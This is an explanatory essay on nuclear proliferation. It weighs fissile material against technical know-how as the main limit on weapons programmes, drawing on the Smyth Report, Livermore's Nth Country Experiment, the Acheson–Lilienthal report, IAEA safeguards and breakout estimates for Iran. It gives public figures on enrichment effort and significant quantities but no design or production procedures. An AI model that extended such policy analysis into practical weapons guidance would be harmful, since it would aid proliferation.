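# Know-how and fissile material as limits on the spread of nuclear weapons

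## What a nuclear weapons programme needs

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seventeen states that had launched a dedicated effort to build a bomb since the 1940s, ten of which had succeeded. Specialists disagree about what makes the work so hard. One way to put the dispute is to ask which single thing a programme lacks would bring the state closest to a weapon if a foreign supplier provided it.

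Many would say that a nuclear weapons programme most needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials that explode. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing them the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Others put more weight on practical skill and the management of large technical teams, which a state cannot acquire just by buying machinery. The disagreement matters to governments that want to slow a programme, because they must decide how much effort to put into guarding material, controlling exports of machines, and monitoring where scientists train.

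### From ore to weapon

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Each split releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, and in the right material this chain reaction grows fast enough to explode. Whether a material is suitable depends on which isotopes it contains. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines an isotope as fissile if neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split it. In discussions of proliferation, "fissile material" usually means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

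Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the fissile isotope, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot fuel a bomb. Plutonium occurs naturally only in traces. A weapons programme therefore has to manufacture its fissile material, using much the same industry that makes fuel for power stations.

*The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) describes the steps in processing uranium. Miners extract the ore, and a mill turns it into a concentrate known as yellowcake. A conversion plant then turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that an enrichment plant can handle as a gas. These steps do not change the uranium's share of U-235. A state can then make highly enriched uranium, or it can make reactor fuel and extract plutonium from the fuel after use.

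Enrichment means raising the share of U-235. Most plants now do it with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 gathers towards the wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many of them in a cascade, in which each stage feeds slightly richer gas to the next. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% U-235. The IAEA classes uranium with less than 20% U-235 as low enriched uranium and anything from 20% upwards as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons typically use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

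Most of the enrichment effort goes into reaching the lower of those percentages. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, 7 are U-235. An ideal plant that lost none of the 7 would have to remove about 860 of the other 993 atoms to reach 5%, about 105 more to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. Real effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but the pattern explains why governments worry about a stockpile at 20% or 60%. As the Congressional Research Service notes, turning it into weapons-grade uranium would take relatively little additional work.

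The plutonium route requires a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. The plutonium remains in the spent fuel, mixed with highly radioactive fission waste, until a plant separates it out in a process called reprocessing.

The historical record does not clearly show whether plutonium or HEU is the easier route. The United States pursued both during the Second World War and finished them at almost the same time. Of the other nine successful states, Hymans lists six that first succeeded with plutonium (the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Israel, India and North Korea) and three with HEU (China, South Africa and Pakistan). Hymans thinks a state's particular technical strengths matter more than anything inherent in either technology.

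All of these steps have peaceful uses, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stresses that none of them alone shows that a state intends to build weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing draw the most attention because a state that masters either could later make fissile material for a bomb.

To judge how much missing material should cause alarm, IAEA inspectors use the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and at 25 kg of U-235 for HEU. Because the HEU figure counts only the U-235, one significant quantity is contained in about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, or 125 kg at 20%. For natural uranium, which has not yet been enriched, the figure is 10 tonnes.

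The significant quantity is an accounting threshold that includes an allowance for processing losses. The IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) presents the same 25 kg and 8 kg as minimum critical masses. The amount a particular state would need depends partly on its technical ability, so skill can to some extent substitute for material.

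Weaponisation turns fissile material into a working, deliverable weapon. Engineers must choose a design, shape the material, make the non-nuclear parts, check that everything works separately and together, and assemble the weapon. The Carnegie Endowment uses the term only for the final assembly, whereas the Congressional Research Service uses it for all the work except producing fissile material. The broader definition suits the dispute better because it separates the material from the work done with it. The last step is delivery, which is fairly undemanding by aircraft, ship or truck, but a ballistic missile requires a warhead that fits inside it and survives the flight.

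The IAEA also publishes estimates of how long a state would take to turn various materials into finished metal components for a bomb. The shortest is 7 to 10 days, for plutonium or HEU already in metal form, and the longest is 3 to 12 months, for low enriched uranium. The agency assumes that the necessary plants exist, that staff have already tested the processes, and that the non-nuclear parts have been built and tested. These assumptions are sensible for an inspectorate, which cannot rule out hidden preparations, but they mean that the short times are not evidence that material is all that matters or that the preparations are easy.

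### The inputs and the organisation that combines them

To complete the chain, a state needs certain inputs, and these are the only things a supplier can hand over or an enemy can destroy. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), the historian Michael Aaron Dennis gives a list that he says is incomplete: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions able to run a large construction project, and somewhere to test. Apart from money, which buys the rest, most of these items fall under four inputs.

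A nuclear weapons programme needs material, equipment, explicit knowledge and tacit knowledge. Material covers uranium and plutonium in any form, from yellowcake to finished metal. Equipment covers reactors, centrifuges, reprocessing plants, machine tools and computers. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) quotes the usual definitions of the two kinds of knowledge, which come from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols and then store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People acquire it through their own practice or from someone who already has it, usually in person.

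MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that laboratory and weapons work involve a good deal of knowledge that is hard to put into words, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Most people can ride one, but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child by handing over a list of instructions. "Know-how" covers both this kind of knowledge and the kind that can be written down. It matters which one a writer means, because a spy who photographs a drawing does not acquire the machinist's judgment.

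The boundaries between the inputs also move over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and a laboratory now needs only someone trained to operate it. A state that buys modern equipment may therefore be buying skill that an earlier programme had to develop, although its staff still have to learn to run it. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge leads to more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait, but does not stop a programme outright.

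A programme needs organisation to combine these inputs. Someone has to recruit the staff, decide which route to pursue, get parts to the people who need them and notice when a team is failing. Hymans argues that keeping centrifuges spinning for months is difficult, but getting large numbers of scientists and technicians to work on such problems with both enthusiasm and care is harder. Because organisation affects every stage, a badly run programme can get little from good machines and capable people.

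### Finding the binding constraint

The binding constraint on a nuclear weapons programme is the input whose supply, if increased alone, would bring the weapon closer. Identifying it is more useful than listing everything the programme needs, because a list of necessary inputs does not show which one is holding the programme back.

Consider an imaginary state, for which all the numbers are invented. It needs 10 years to produce enough fissile material. Its design work takes 3 years, and a separate team can do it in parallel. Assembly takes 1 more year and cannot begin until both the material and the design are ready. The total is the longer of the two parallel tasks plus the time for assembly:

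total = max(material, design) + assembly = max(10, 3) + 1 = 11 years.

| What the state receives (invented numbers) | Material | Design | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 3 years | 1 year | 11 years |
| A finished design | 10 years | 0 | 1 year | 11 years |
| Enough fissile material | 0 | 3 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 year | 1 year |

Being given a finished design would not shorten the programme, because the design takes three years and the material takes ten. Being given the material would cut the total from 11 years to four. Know-how would then be the limit, since the state would still need three years to design the weapon, and a finished design would save it those three years. Faster assembly would help in every case, but by at most a year.

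The example treats "material" as a single block of time, but producing fissile material itself requires equipment and know-how. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state spends 2 of the 10 years building an enrichment plant and 8 learning to run it. A supplier who delivers the finished plant saves the state 2 years. A supplier who sends an experienced crew that cuts the learning from 8 years to 1 saves it 7, as much as a gift of the material itself. Part of the disagreement among specialists comes from this overlap. A specialist can hold both that producing fissile material is the longest stage and that skill is the reason it takes so long. Carrigan argues that even if governments cut off the supply of materials completely, people with the right knowledge could make more.

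A programme's needs also depend on how many weapons the state wants. Stolen or donated material for one bomb is used up in making it, whereas a plant with a trained workforce can keep producing more. The gift that most speeds up a first weapon may therefore do little for a state that wants an arsenal.

US estimates for Iran have the same structure as the invented example. The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme kept the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, using declared plants, at a year or more. US intelligence estimated that turning the uranium into a weapon would also take a year, and assumed that Iran could do both tasks in parallel, for a total of about one year. Because the tasks would take equally long, help with only one would not have shortened the total. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began expanding its enrichment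 the following year. By March 2022, the Congressional Research Service reports, the estimate for producing the uranium had fallen to as little as one week. The estimate for building the weapon was still about a year, so the total had hardly changed and now depended on that task.

These are official judgments about a programme that nobody saw completed, and they do not all agree. A State Department official attributed the one-year estimate for weaponisation to gaps in Iran's knowledge. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, estimated "several months" in 2023 without explaining the figure. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, which may have shifted the limit again. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, reported that US agencies had put the overall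 time at nine months before those strikes and a year after them.

If the limit can change within one country in a few years, it can also differ between countries that start with different resources. Of the seventeen states that Hymans counted, only India had ready access to separated fissile material when it launched its project, in 1964. It tested a device ten years later, whereas successful projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average. India's head start in material did not make it faster than average, but one case proves little, and the dates do not show how hard the Indian government was pushing in any given year.

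Whether a state wants a bomb is a separate question from how soon it could build one. Fewer than ten states have nuclear weapons today. Hymans argues that the main reason is a lack of desire, since many more states have long had the basic technical and industrial means but most leaders shy away from the decision. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans also doubts the common assumption that more than forty states could build a bomb within a few years if they chose to. Both claims can be true, since a government may not want a weapon and may also underestimate how long one would take to build. Evidence about which input is scarce has to come from the few states that tried, and much of their record is still secret.

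## How far published design knowledge goes

A weapon design is explicit knowledge, and the United States has kept its designs secret since 1945. Secrecy helps only while outsiders cannot work out a design themselves. People who think outsiders can do so usually cite a 1960s experiment in which a US weapons laboratory asked young physicists to design a bomb from published sources, and a 2004 statement by the head of the IAEA that 40 or more countries had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons.

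### What the United States published in 1945

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote the history, which became known as the Smyth Report. It named the main laboratories and production sites and, according to the Nuclear Museum, outlined the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction.

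Officials supported publishing the Smyth Report for opposite reasons. Smyth recalled in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962) that some wanted citizens to understand a weapon that would change world politics. Others wanted to protect secrets. They reasoned that so many people had worked on the project that some were bound to talk, and that an official account would limit what they could disclose.

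Smyth's drafts went much further than the published text. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, traced what the censors cut by using Smyth's letters to J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the laboratory that designed the bomb. The censors kept the basic nuclear physics and removed the work on the weapon itself, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the metallurgy out because an average scientist without the necessary materials would find that work extremely difficult. In effect, the government published what a physicist elsewhere could deduce and held back what its own staff had learned by handling the material. The report had only two paragraphs on the Hanford site, which made the plutonium and had used a fifth of the project's resources.

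These cuts also shaped how people think about the bomb. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* traces the popular story of the bomb as a physicists' triumph to the Smyth Report. It argues that the physics was relatively simple compared with the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy. People who accept the popular story are likely to overestimate how close a good design brings a state to a weapon.

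Scientists around the world knew the basic principles before the US project got under way in 1940, and Hiroshima showed them that a bomb was possible. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes Groves's 1945 testimony that the "big secret" was that the thing went off. Smyth thought that after Hiroshima, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually build a bomb, though continued secrecy might have delayed it by a few months, or even a year or two.

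Smyth was defending a decision he had taken part in, and he conceded that nobody could estimate how much other countries had gained from US publications or from spies. But he made a good comparison with the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union built very quickly even though the United States never officially released information on it. He also insisted that his report was not a blueprint. For example, it omitted a physical effect that had almost prevented the Hanford plant from operating, and knowing about that effect would have been enormously valuable to anyone building a similar plant.

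### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and US analysts were worrying about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of others would follow. That spring the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began an experiment to find out how much a small country could do without access to secrets. The participants' goal was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a militarily significant explosive yield. The laboratory never put a number on that yield, and told them only that a few such weapons should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

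Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and added a third, Robert Selden, in 1965. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that Dobson had worked on radioactive decay and the magnetic properties of nuclei, Pipkorn on solids, and Selden on liquid helium, and that none had training in weapons physics or knew much even about reactors. Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate this. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) says the three had "no nuclear knowledge", which is hardly true of Dobson.

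The physicists could read anything unclassified. Livermore's support staff would run calculations and experiments for them, but would use only techniques from the open literature and volunteer nothing. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who introduced the later briefings, compared his colleagues to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston, without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way. The physicists and their supervising committee communicated only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away by looking surprised. The physicists also needed security clearances, because US law treated any weapon design as secret as soon as it was created, even if it drew only on public sources.

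Livermore had planned for the work to take one year. It took almost three, but most of it was part-time. By December 1966 the team had put in about three person-years. Nearly half of that went on the final report and other documentation, so the design itself took somewhat more than one and a half person-years. The physicists had also chosen the harder of two basic approaches, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and they believed they could have finished the other much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

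### How good the design was

Nobody built the device. Livermore's designers assessed it with calculations and gave the physicists the results of a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Frank edited a summary report the same year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released a version from which government reviewers removed the main conclusions, the bibliography and nearly all the technical content. In the surviving text, the physicists call their design "credible without a test" and say they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

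That was the designers' own assessment, and the reviewers at Livermore were less confident. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, collected the uncensored parts of their critique. Their more detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, and they thought the team had no good reason to be confident in its predicted yield. Wellerstein concluded that there was no public evidence that the design would have worked, and that citing the experiment to show that nuclear weapons are easy to design may mislead readers. In his view, the United States and the Soviet Union trusted their own designs because they had corrected their methods using the results of thousands of test explosions.

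The 2025 release weakens part of this objection. It includes a transcript of the briefings that Dobson and Selden gave to US agencies, in which Frank told the audience that the success of the experiment was an unclassified fact. A State Department memo also described the result as a "workable" design, and Livermore's supervising committee had baked the physicists a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club". Decades later Dobson recalled Frank telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein points out that this could mean anything from about a kiloton upwards. The accounts are consistent if the design would have exploded but the physicists could not reliably predict its yield. That uncertainty would matter to a government that wanted to rely on such a weapon without testing it.

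Success also depended on who the physicists were. Frank suggested that not just any three could have done it, since Livermore selected its postdoctoral researchers strictly and these were in the top quarter of new American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to draw on. They also had a weapons laboratory's computers and experimental staff. The staff followed the rule about published techniques, but people who run such experiments for a living probably do them better than beginners would.

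The open literature still left the physicists with a good deal to do. When audiences asked about the difficulties, the physicists answered that a major part of the problem was "to come up with the right questions". The Department of Energy still withholds a list of publications that anyone could once have read, perhaps because the list would show a newcomer where to look. In Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, Wellerstein called such heavy redaction silly, given that the experiment was meant to show that secrecy would not stop a country from designing a weapon. He also noted that without the details, historians cannot tell whether the physicists retraced the path of the original designers or found another one.

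### What the experiment left out

Frank told his audiences that Livermore had deliberately set aside "the first major technical problem", producing the nuclear material, and had also excluded engineering and fabrication. The physicists did not machine any plutonium, assemble a weapon or recruit a workforce.

In an appendix to the summary report, the author estimated what a small country would need to make five to ten weapons a year, including work outside the experiment. Producing the plutonium would be the major expense. The reactor and processing plants would typically cost $60 million at the prices of the time. Running them would cost about $10 million a year and take several hundred people, compared with the three who produced the design.

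### Forty countries with the know-how

In *Verification and diplomacy, used in conjunction, can be effective* (2004), a speech to the IAEA's members that September, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, said that "some estimates" put the number of countries with the know-how to produce nuclear weapons at 40 or more. He did not name the source of this much-quoted figure. In the same sentence, he warned that "if they have the required fissile material", the world was relying mainly on their good intentions. He used the estimates to argue for tighter control of the material, including an end to the production of HEU and plutonium for weapons.

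The next day, The Seattle Times' *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004) quoted the sentence without the clause about fissile material, and reported that more than 40 countries with peaceful nuclear programmes could retool them to make weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan recounts in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010) that the Austrian government changed "know-how" to "technical capability" in a 2007 statement. Greenpeace had already gone further in 2005, turning a statement about what people in 40 countries knew into a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months".

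Sagan also criticized how scholars count capable states. In 1984 Stephen Meyer published a list of 34 states that had a latent capability in 1982, based on ten indicators of industry and expertise. Because Meyer could not directly measure whether a state had suitable specialists, he assumed that it had enough nuclear engineers if it had operated a research reactor for three years, and enough explosives and electronics experts if it made cars, or assembled them and also made radios and televisions. Richard Stoll later extended the list to 1992 and counted 48 states, but he dropped Meyer's requirement that a state have its own uranium because he assumed that any state could buy it. Hymans at first accepted Stoll's count, but by 2013 he doubted that so many states could build a bomb quickly.

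A similar index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke put Trinidad and Tobago closer to a weapon in 2001 than North Korea. Trinidad and Tobago had no uranium and had never run a research reactor, while North Korea had already separated plutonium and would test a bomb in 2006. Sagan argues that such counts confuse whether a state could eventually build a weapon without outside help with how quickly it could build one from where it stands now. He thinks the speed depends above all on whether the state has enrichment or reprocessing plants.

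How quickly a state could build a weapon also depends on what kind it wants. Outside observers often say that Japan, which has an advanced nuclear industry, could make one in six months to a year. According to press reports that Sagan cites, an internal Japanese government study estimated three to five years, because it assumed that Japan would want a warhead small enough for a missile and would first have to expand its plants.

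The counts neglect material, as Sagan's criticism shows, and they are just as weak on skill. A car industry is poor evidence that a country has people who could make the parts of a nuclear weapon. If ElBaradei's figure came from such counts, it shows that many countries have a broad industrial base, but it shows very little about which of them have people with those skills.

### From a design to a weapon

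People often conclude from the Livermore experiment that knowledge no longer limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), for instance, concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium and uranium, not scientific know-how. This conclusion follows only if outsiders can reach a workable design, a state with a design knows enough to build the weapon, and obtaining the material does not itself depend on scarce knowledge.

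There is good evidence that outsiders can produce a weapon design. The Carnegie Endowment judges that most states could draw up a blueprint for an early type of bomb, and notes that several American college students have produced plausible ones. Computers have also improved enormously since 1967. Some doubt remains about how well an untested design would perform, but a government could hardly count on secrecy about basic designs to stop a determined state.

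A state with a design may still be unable to build the weapon. Dobson and Selden later said that a machine shop could have made their device from the final report, but no machine shop tried. Iraq spent several years on the non-nuclear parts of a weapon and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, had still not succeeded by the 1991 Gulf War. Frank himself told the agencies that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider the understanding behind them much harder to transfer. Livermore's physicists gained some of that understanding by working out the design themselves, which a state that buys or steals a design has not done.

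Producing fissile material also takes know-how, as the enrichment plant example showed. The experiment did not test how hard that know-how is to acquire, because Livermore excluded such work from the start, so it is also poor evidence for the opposite view, that practical skill is the main obstacle.

The experiment suggests that design is seldom the slowest part of a programme. The three physicists needed less than three years, while states took 14 years on average to produce significant quantities of enriched uranium with centrifuges, according to figures from a US government laboratory that Sagan reproduces. Sagan warns that such averages mix advanced economies with poorer ones and do not account for changes in export controls. The averages also do not separate the years states spent obtaining centrifuges from the years they spent learning to make them work.

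## The case that fissile material is the main barrier

If design is seldom the slowest part of a weapons programme, the slowest part is probably producing the plutonium or HEU, which the Livermore physicists did not have to do. People who see this as the main barrier argue that a weapon cannot exist without fissile material, and that making it takes years in large plants that outsiders can often see. They add that inspectors can count and guard material but not knowledge.

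A weapons programme can work around most shortages, but not a lack of fissile material. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993) judges that a competent team could design a simple fission weapon without advanced computers and could be confident, without a nuclear test, that it would detonate. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and plutonium production also starts from it. Moody's *Safeguarding Nuclear Expertise* (1997) sums up the premise behind international controls as "No nuclear material - no bomb". The Office of Technology Assessment report also judges that a state that managed to import weapons-usable material outside those controls would bypass most of the technical obstacles that other governments have put in its way.

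The same analysts called material production the most visible stage short of a nuclear test, but some facilities are easier to detect than others. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) notes that satellites can pick out a reactor's buildings, cooling towers and waste heat, whereas an enrichment plant can be compact and may be detectable mainly through the parts its owners buy abroad. All ten weapons programmes examined in the study drew foreign suspicion, though Iraq kept one of its enrichment methods secret until inspectors arrived after the 1991 Gulf War.

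### What the Manhattan Project spent on material

The Manhattan Project's spending shows how large the task was for the first country to attempt it. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives that spending through 1945, using figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
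| Oak Ridge | Mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Uranium and other raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Weapon design | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up for the reactors | 27 | 1% |
| Total | | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the fissile material, together cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Even the raw materials cost more than Los Alamos.

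Labour followed the same pattern. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found that contractor employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, with at most a couple of thousand of those employees at Los Alamos and its related sites. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, by 1945 about 75,000 people lived at Oak Ridge and 15,000 at Richland, next to Hanford, compared with 6,000 at Los Alamos.

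These figures overstate what a later programme would need. The United States built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, and for producing plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. Cost is also a poor guide to the main barrier, since the most expensive task may not be the one that determines how long the project takes.

The totals also don't separate out spending on scarce skill. Wellerstein (2013) calculated in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that nearly three-quarters of the money paid for building and equipping the sites, and the rest for running them. Turnover among construction workers was about 20% a month at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. Managers who could replace workers that quickly were probably not relying on them for rare skills. The engineers who designed the plants and made them work did have rare skills, but their pay was a small share of such a large payroll.

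### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the analysis to five consultants, including Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

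The consultants first considered a system in which governments would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. They unanimously concluded that this would not be enough. Making material for power stations involves much the same work as making it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. One type of enrichment plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual people as well as instruments. The inspecting agency would also have to know as much about the technology as the operators did, and the consultants doubted that talented people would want such dreary police work.

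The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can convert into fissile material. The Authority would also have a monopoly on "dangerous" activities, meaning those that helped to solve one of the main problems of making a bomb: obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or U-235, or turning either into weapons. These activities included mining uranium, enriching it, and running reactors that made plutonium. States and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine or operate small research reactors.

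Under the monopoly, no one would need to guess at a government's intentions. If a government opened its own uranium mine, that alone would be a warning, whatever it said the mine was for.

The consultants listed research on atomic explosives as dangerous and wrote that the US monopoly rested on both knowledge and physical facilities. But they expected the monopoly on knowledge to disappear. They thought that sharing the theory might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no time at all, and would not pass on the know-how that people gain only by making the weapons. As more knowledge became public, they expected American security to depend increasingly on where the plants and stockpiles were. The plan therefore spread these among several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no lasting advantage.

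Negotiations at the United Nations failed, and governments never created the Authority.

### Why inspectors count material

The IAEA's safeguards kept the 1946 focus on material but left the plants under national control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. The agency's inspectors compare the operators' records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The system thus relies heavily on inspection, which the consultants had thought would not be enough on its own.

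Fissile material can be tracked by inventory because it can't be copied. If an operator secretly removes ten kilograms of plutonium, the plant has ten kilograms less, and a careful measurement may reveal the loss. Know-how can't be tracked this way, because an engineer who teaches a colleague how to run the plant still has the knowledge afterward.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from seeking or receiving help in making them. But as Moody notes, it does not require the IAEA to verify that they comply with this ban. The treaty's negotiators could not agree on when "manufacture" begins, so they left the word vague. They also included a promise of the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful uses, which makes it hard to restrict teaching.

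Moody considered this a serious gap, especially after the Soviet Union collapsed and its weapons scientists lost their incomes. An official familiar with a secret 1992 US intelligence assessment said, "It's the people who really count". But Moody reported that the open literature contained no confirmed case of a Russian weapon designer helping another country's programme. Extending safeguards to research would be intrusive, and Moody acknowledged that the IAEA lacked the money for it.

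By 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that safeguards had made it very difficult to divert significant amounts of material from declared plants. It thought secret production was probably the greater danger, and noted that the IAEA had little power to search for undeclared sites. Many states have since accepted wider inspections. A secret plant needs people who can make it work, so success in guarding known material makes know-how more important. Inspectors sensibly track material because it is easier to count than skill, but that does not show that material is scarcer.

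### The work stored in a stockpile

Separative work is the standard measure of the effort needed to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238 when a plant turns a quantity of uranium into a smaller, richer quantity and some waste. It depends only on the amounts of uranium and their concentrations of uranium-235, so it is the same for every kind of machine, though a better machine does more of it in a year.

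Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach 93%, according to *Iran's Nuclear Progress*, from the United States Institute of Peace. In 2026, the physicist John Holdren calculated this share for levels below 93% in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, but he did not give a figure for 20%.

| Enrichment of the stockpile | Work already done | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|
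| 5% | 71% | 29% |
| 20% | about 90% | about 10% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes at the start. A plant must process more than 200 kg of natural uranium to make one kilogram of weapons-grade product, but only about 20 kg if it starts with uranium already enriched to 5%.

Uranium enriched to 60% needs little further work to reach weapons-grade, though published figures differ slightly. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) gives the share of the work already done as "over 90%", and the physicist Rob Goldston puts it at 99%. The share depends on how much U-235 the plant leaves in its waste and on whether weapons-grade means 90% or 93%.

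A stockpile of enriched uranium also weakens the claim that outsiders will detect the work. Lincy and Milhollin explain that a state with such a stockpile could finish enriching it to weapons grade at a smaller site, which would be easier to hide. The state would still have to turn the material into a weapon.

### How states chose between uranium and plutonium

Uranium deposits rarely determined which fissile material a country chose, which suggests that finding uranium was not the main difficulty. Grape and colleagues examined why the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa, Sweden, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Iran chose HEU, plutonium or both, and concluded that uranium resources had affected the choice in only one case. Most of the states had enough uranium for either route. It is not entirely clear which state was the exception, because the study lists domestic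 uranium among Sweden's reasons for choosing plutonium but also attributes South Africa's choice of HEU to the hope of selling enriched uranium.

International relations mattered far more in the choice between plutonium and uranium. France supplied Israel with a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Israel took the plutonium route. India also took the plutonium route, using a Canadian reactor and American help with reprocessing. Pakistan began with plutonium but put uranium first after the metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge information from the Netherlands. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran and North Korea, which also shifted towards uranium. Israel bombed Iraq's French-built reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to uranium enrichment when it could not replace the reactor.

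Grape and colleagues found little sign that the wish for secrecy or the choice of aircraft or missiles decided which route states took. Existing nuclear facilities and competence mattered more. The sample leaves out Britain, France and China, and the reasons the study gives for secretive governments' choices are partly guesswork. The study also explains only which route states took, not how quickly they succeeded. Still, it suggests that states tended to choose whichever route their foreign contacts and specialists made possible.

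### Material as stored know-how

Fissile material may be scarce mainly because the skill to make it is scarce, as in the invented example of the enrichment plant. If so, a state that receives HEU benefits from other people's enrichment skill, as well as their work, without having to learn how to enrich uranium itself.

A lack of ore or of basic physics knowledge does not explain the scarcity of fissile material very well. Wellerstein argues that German scientists during the war were not too far from understanding how a bomb would work, but that Germany never came close to producing the material on an industrial scale. That would have required money, machinery and labour as well as engineers with the right skills. The history of foreign help does not show whether equipment or expertise matters more, because a supplier who delivers a working reactor usually provides both.

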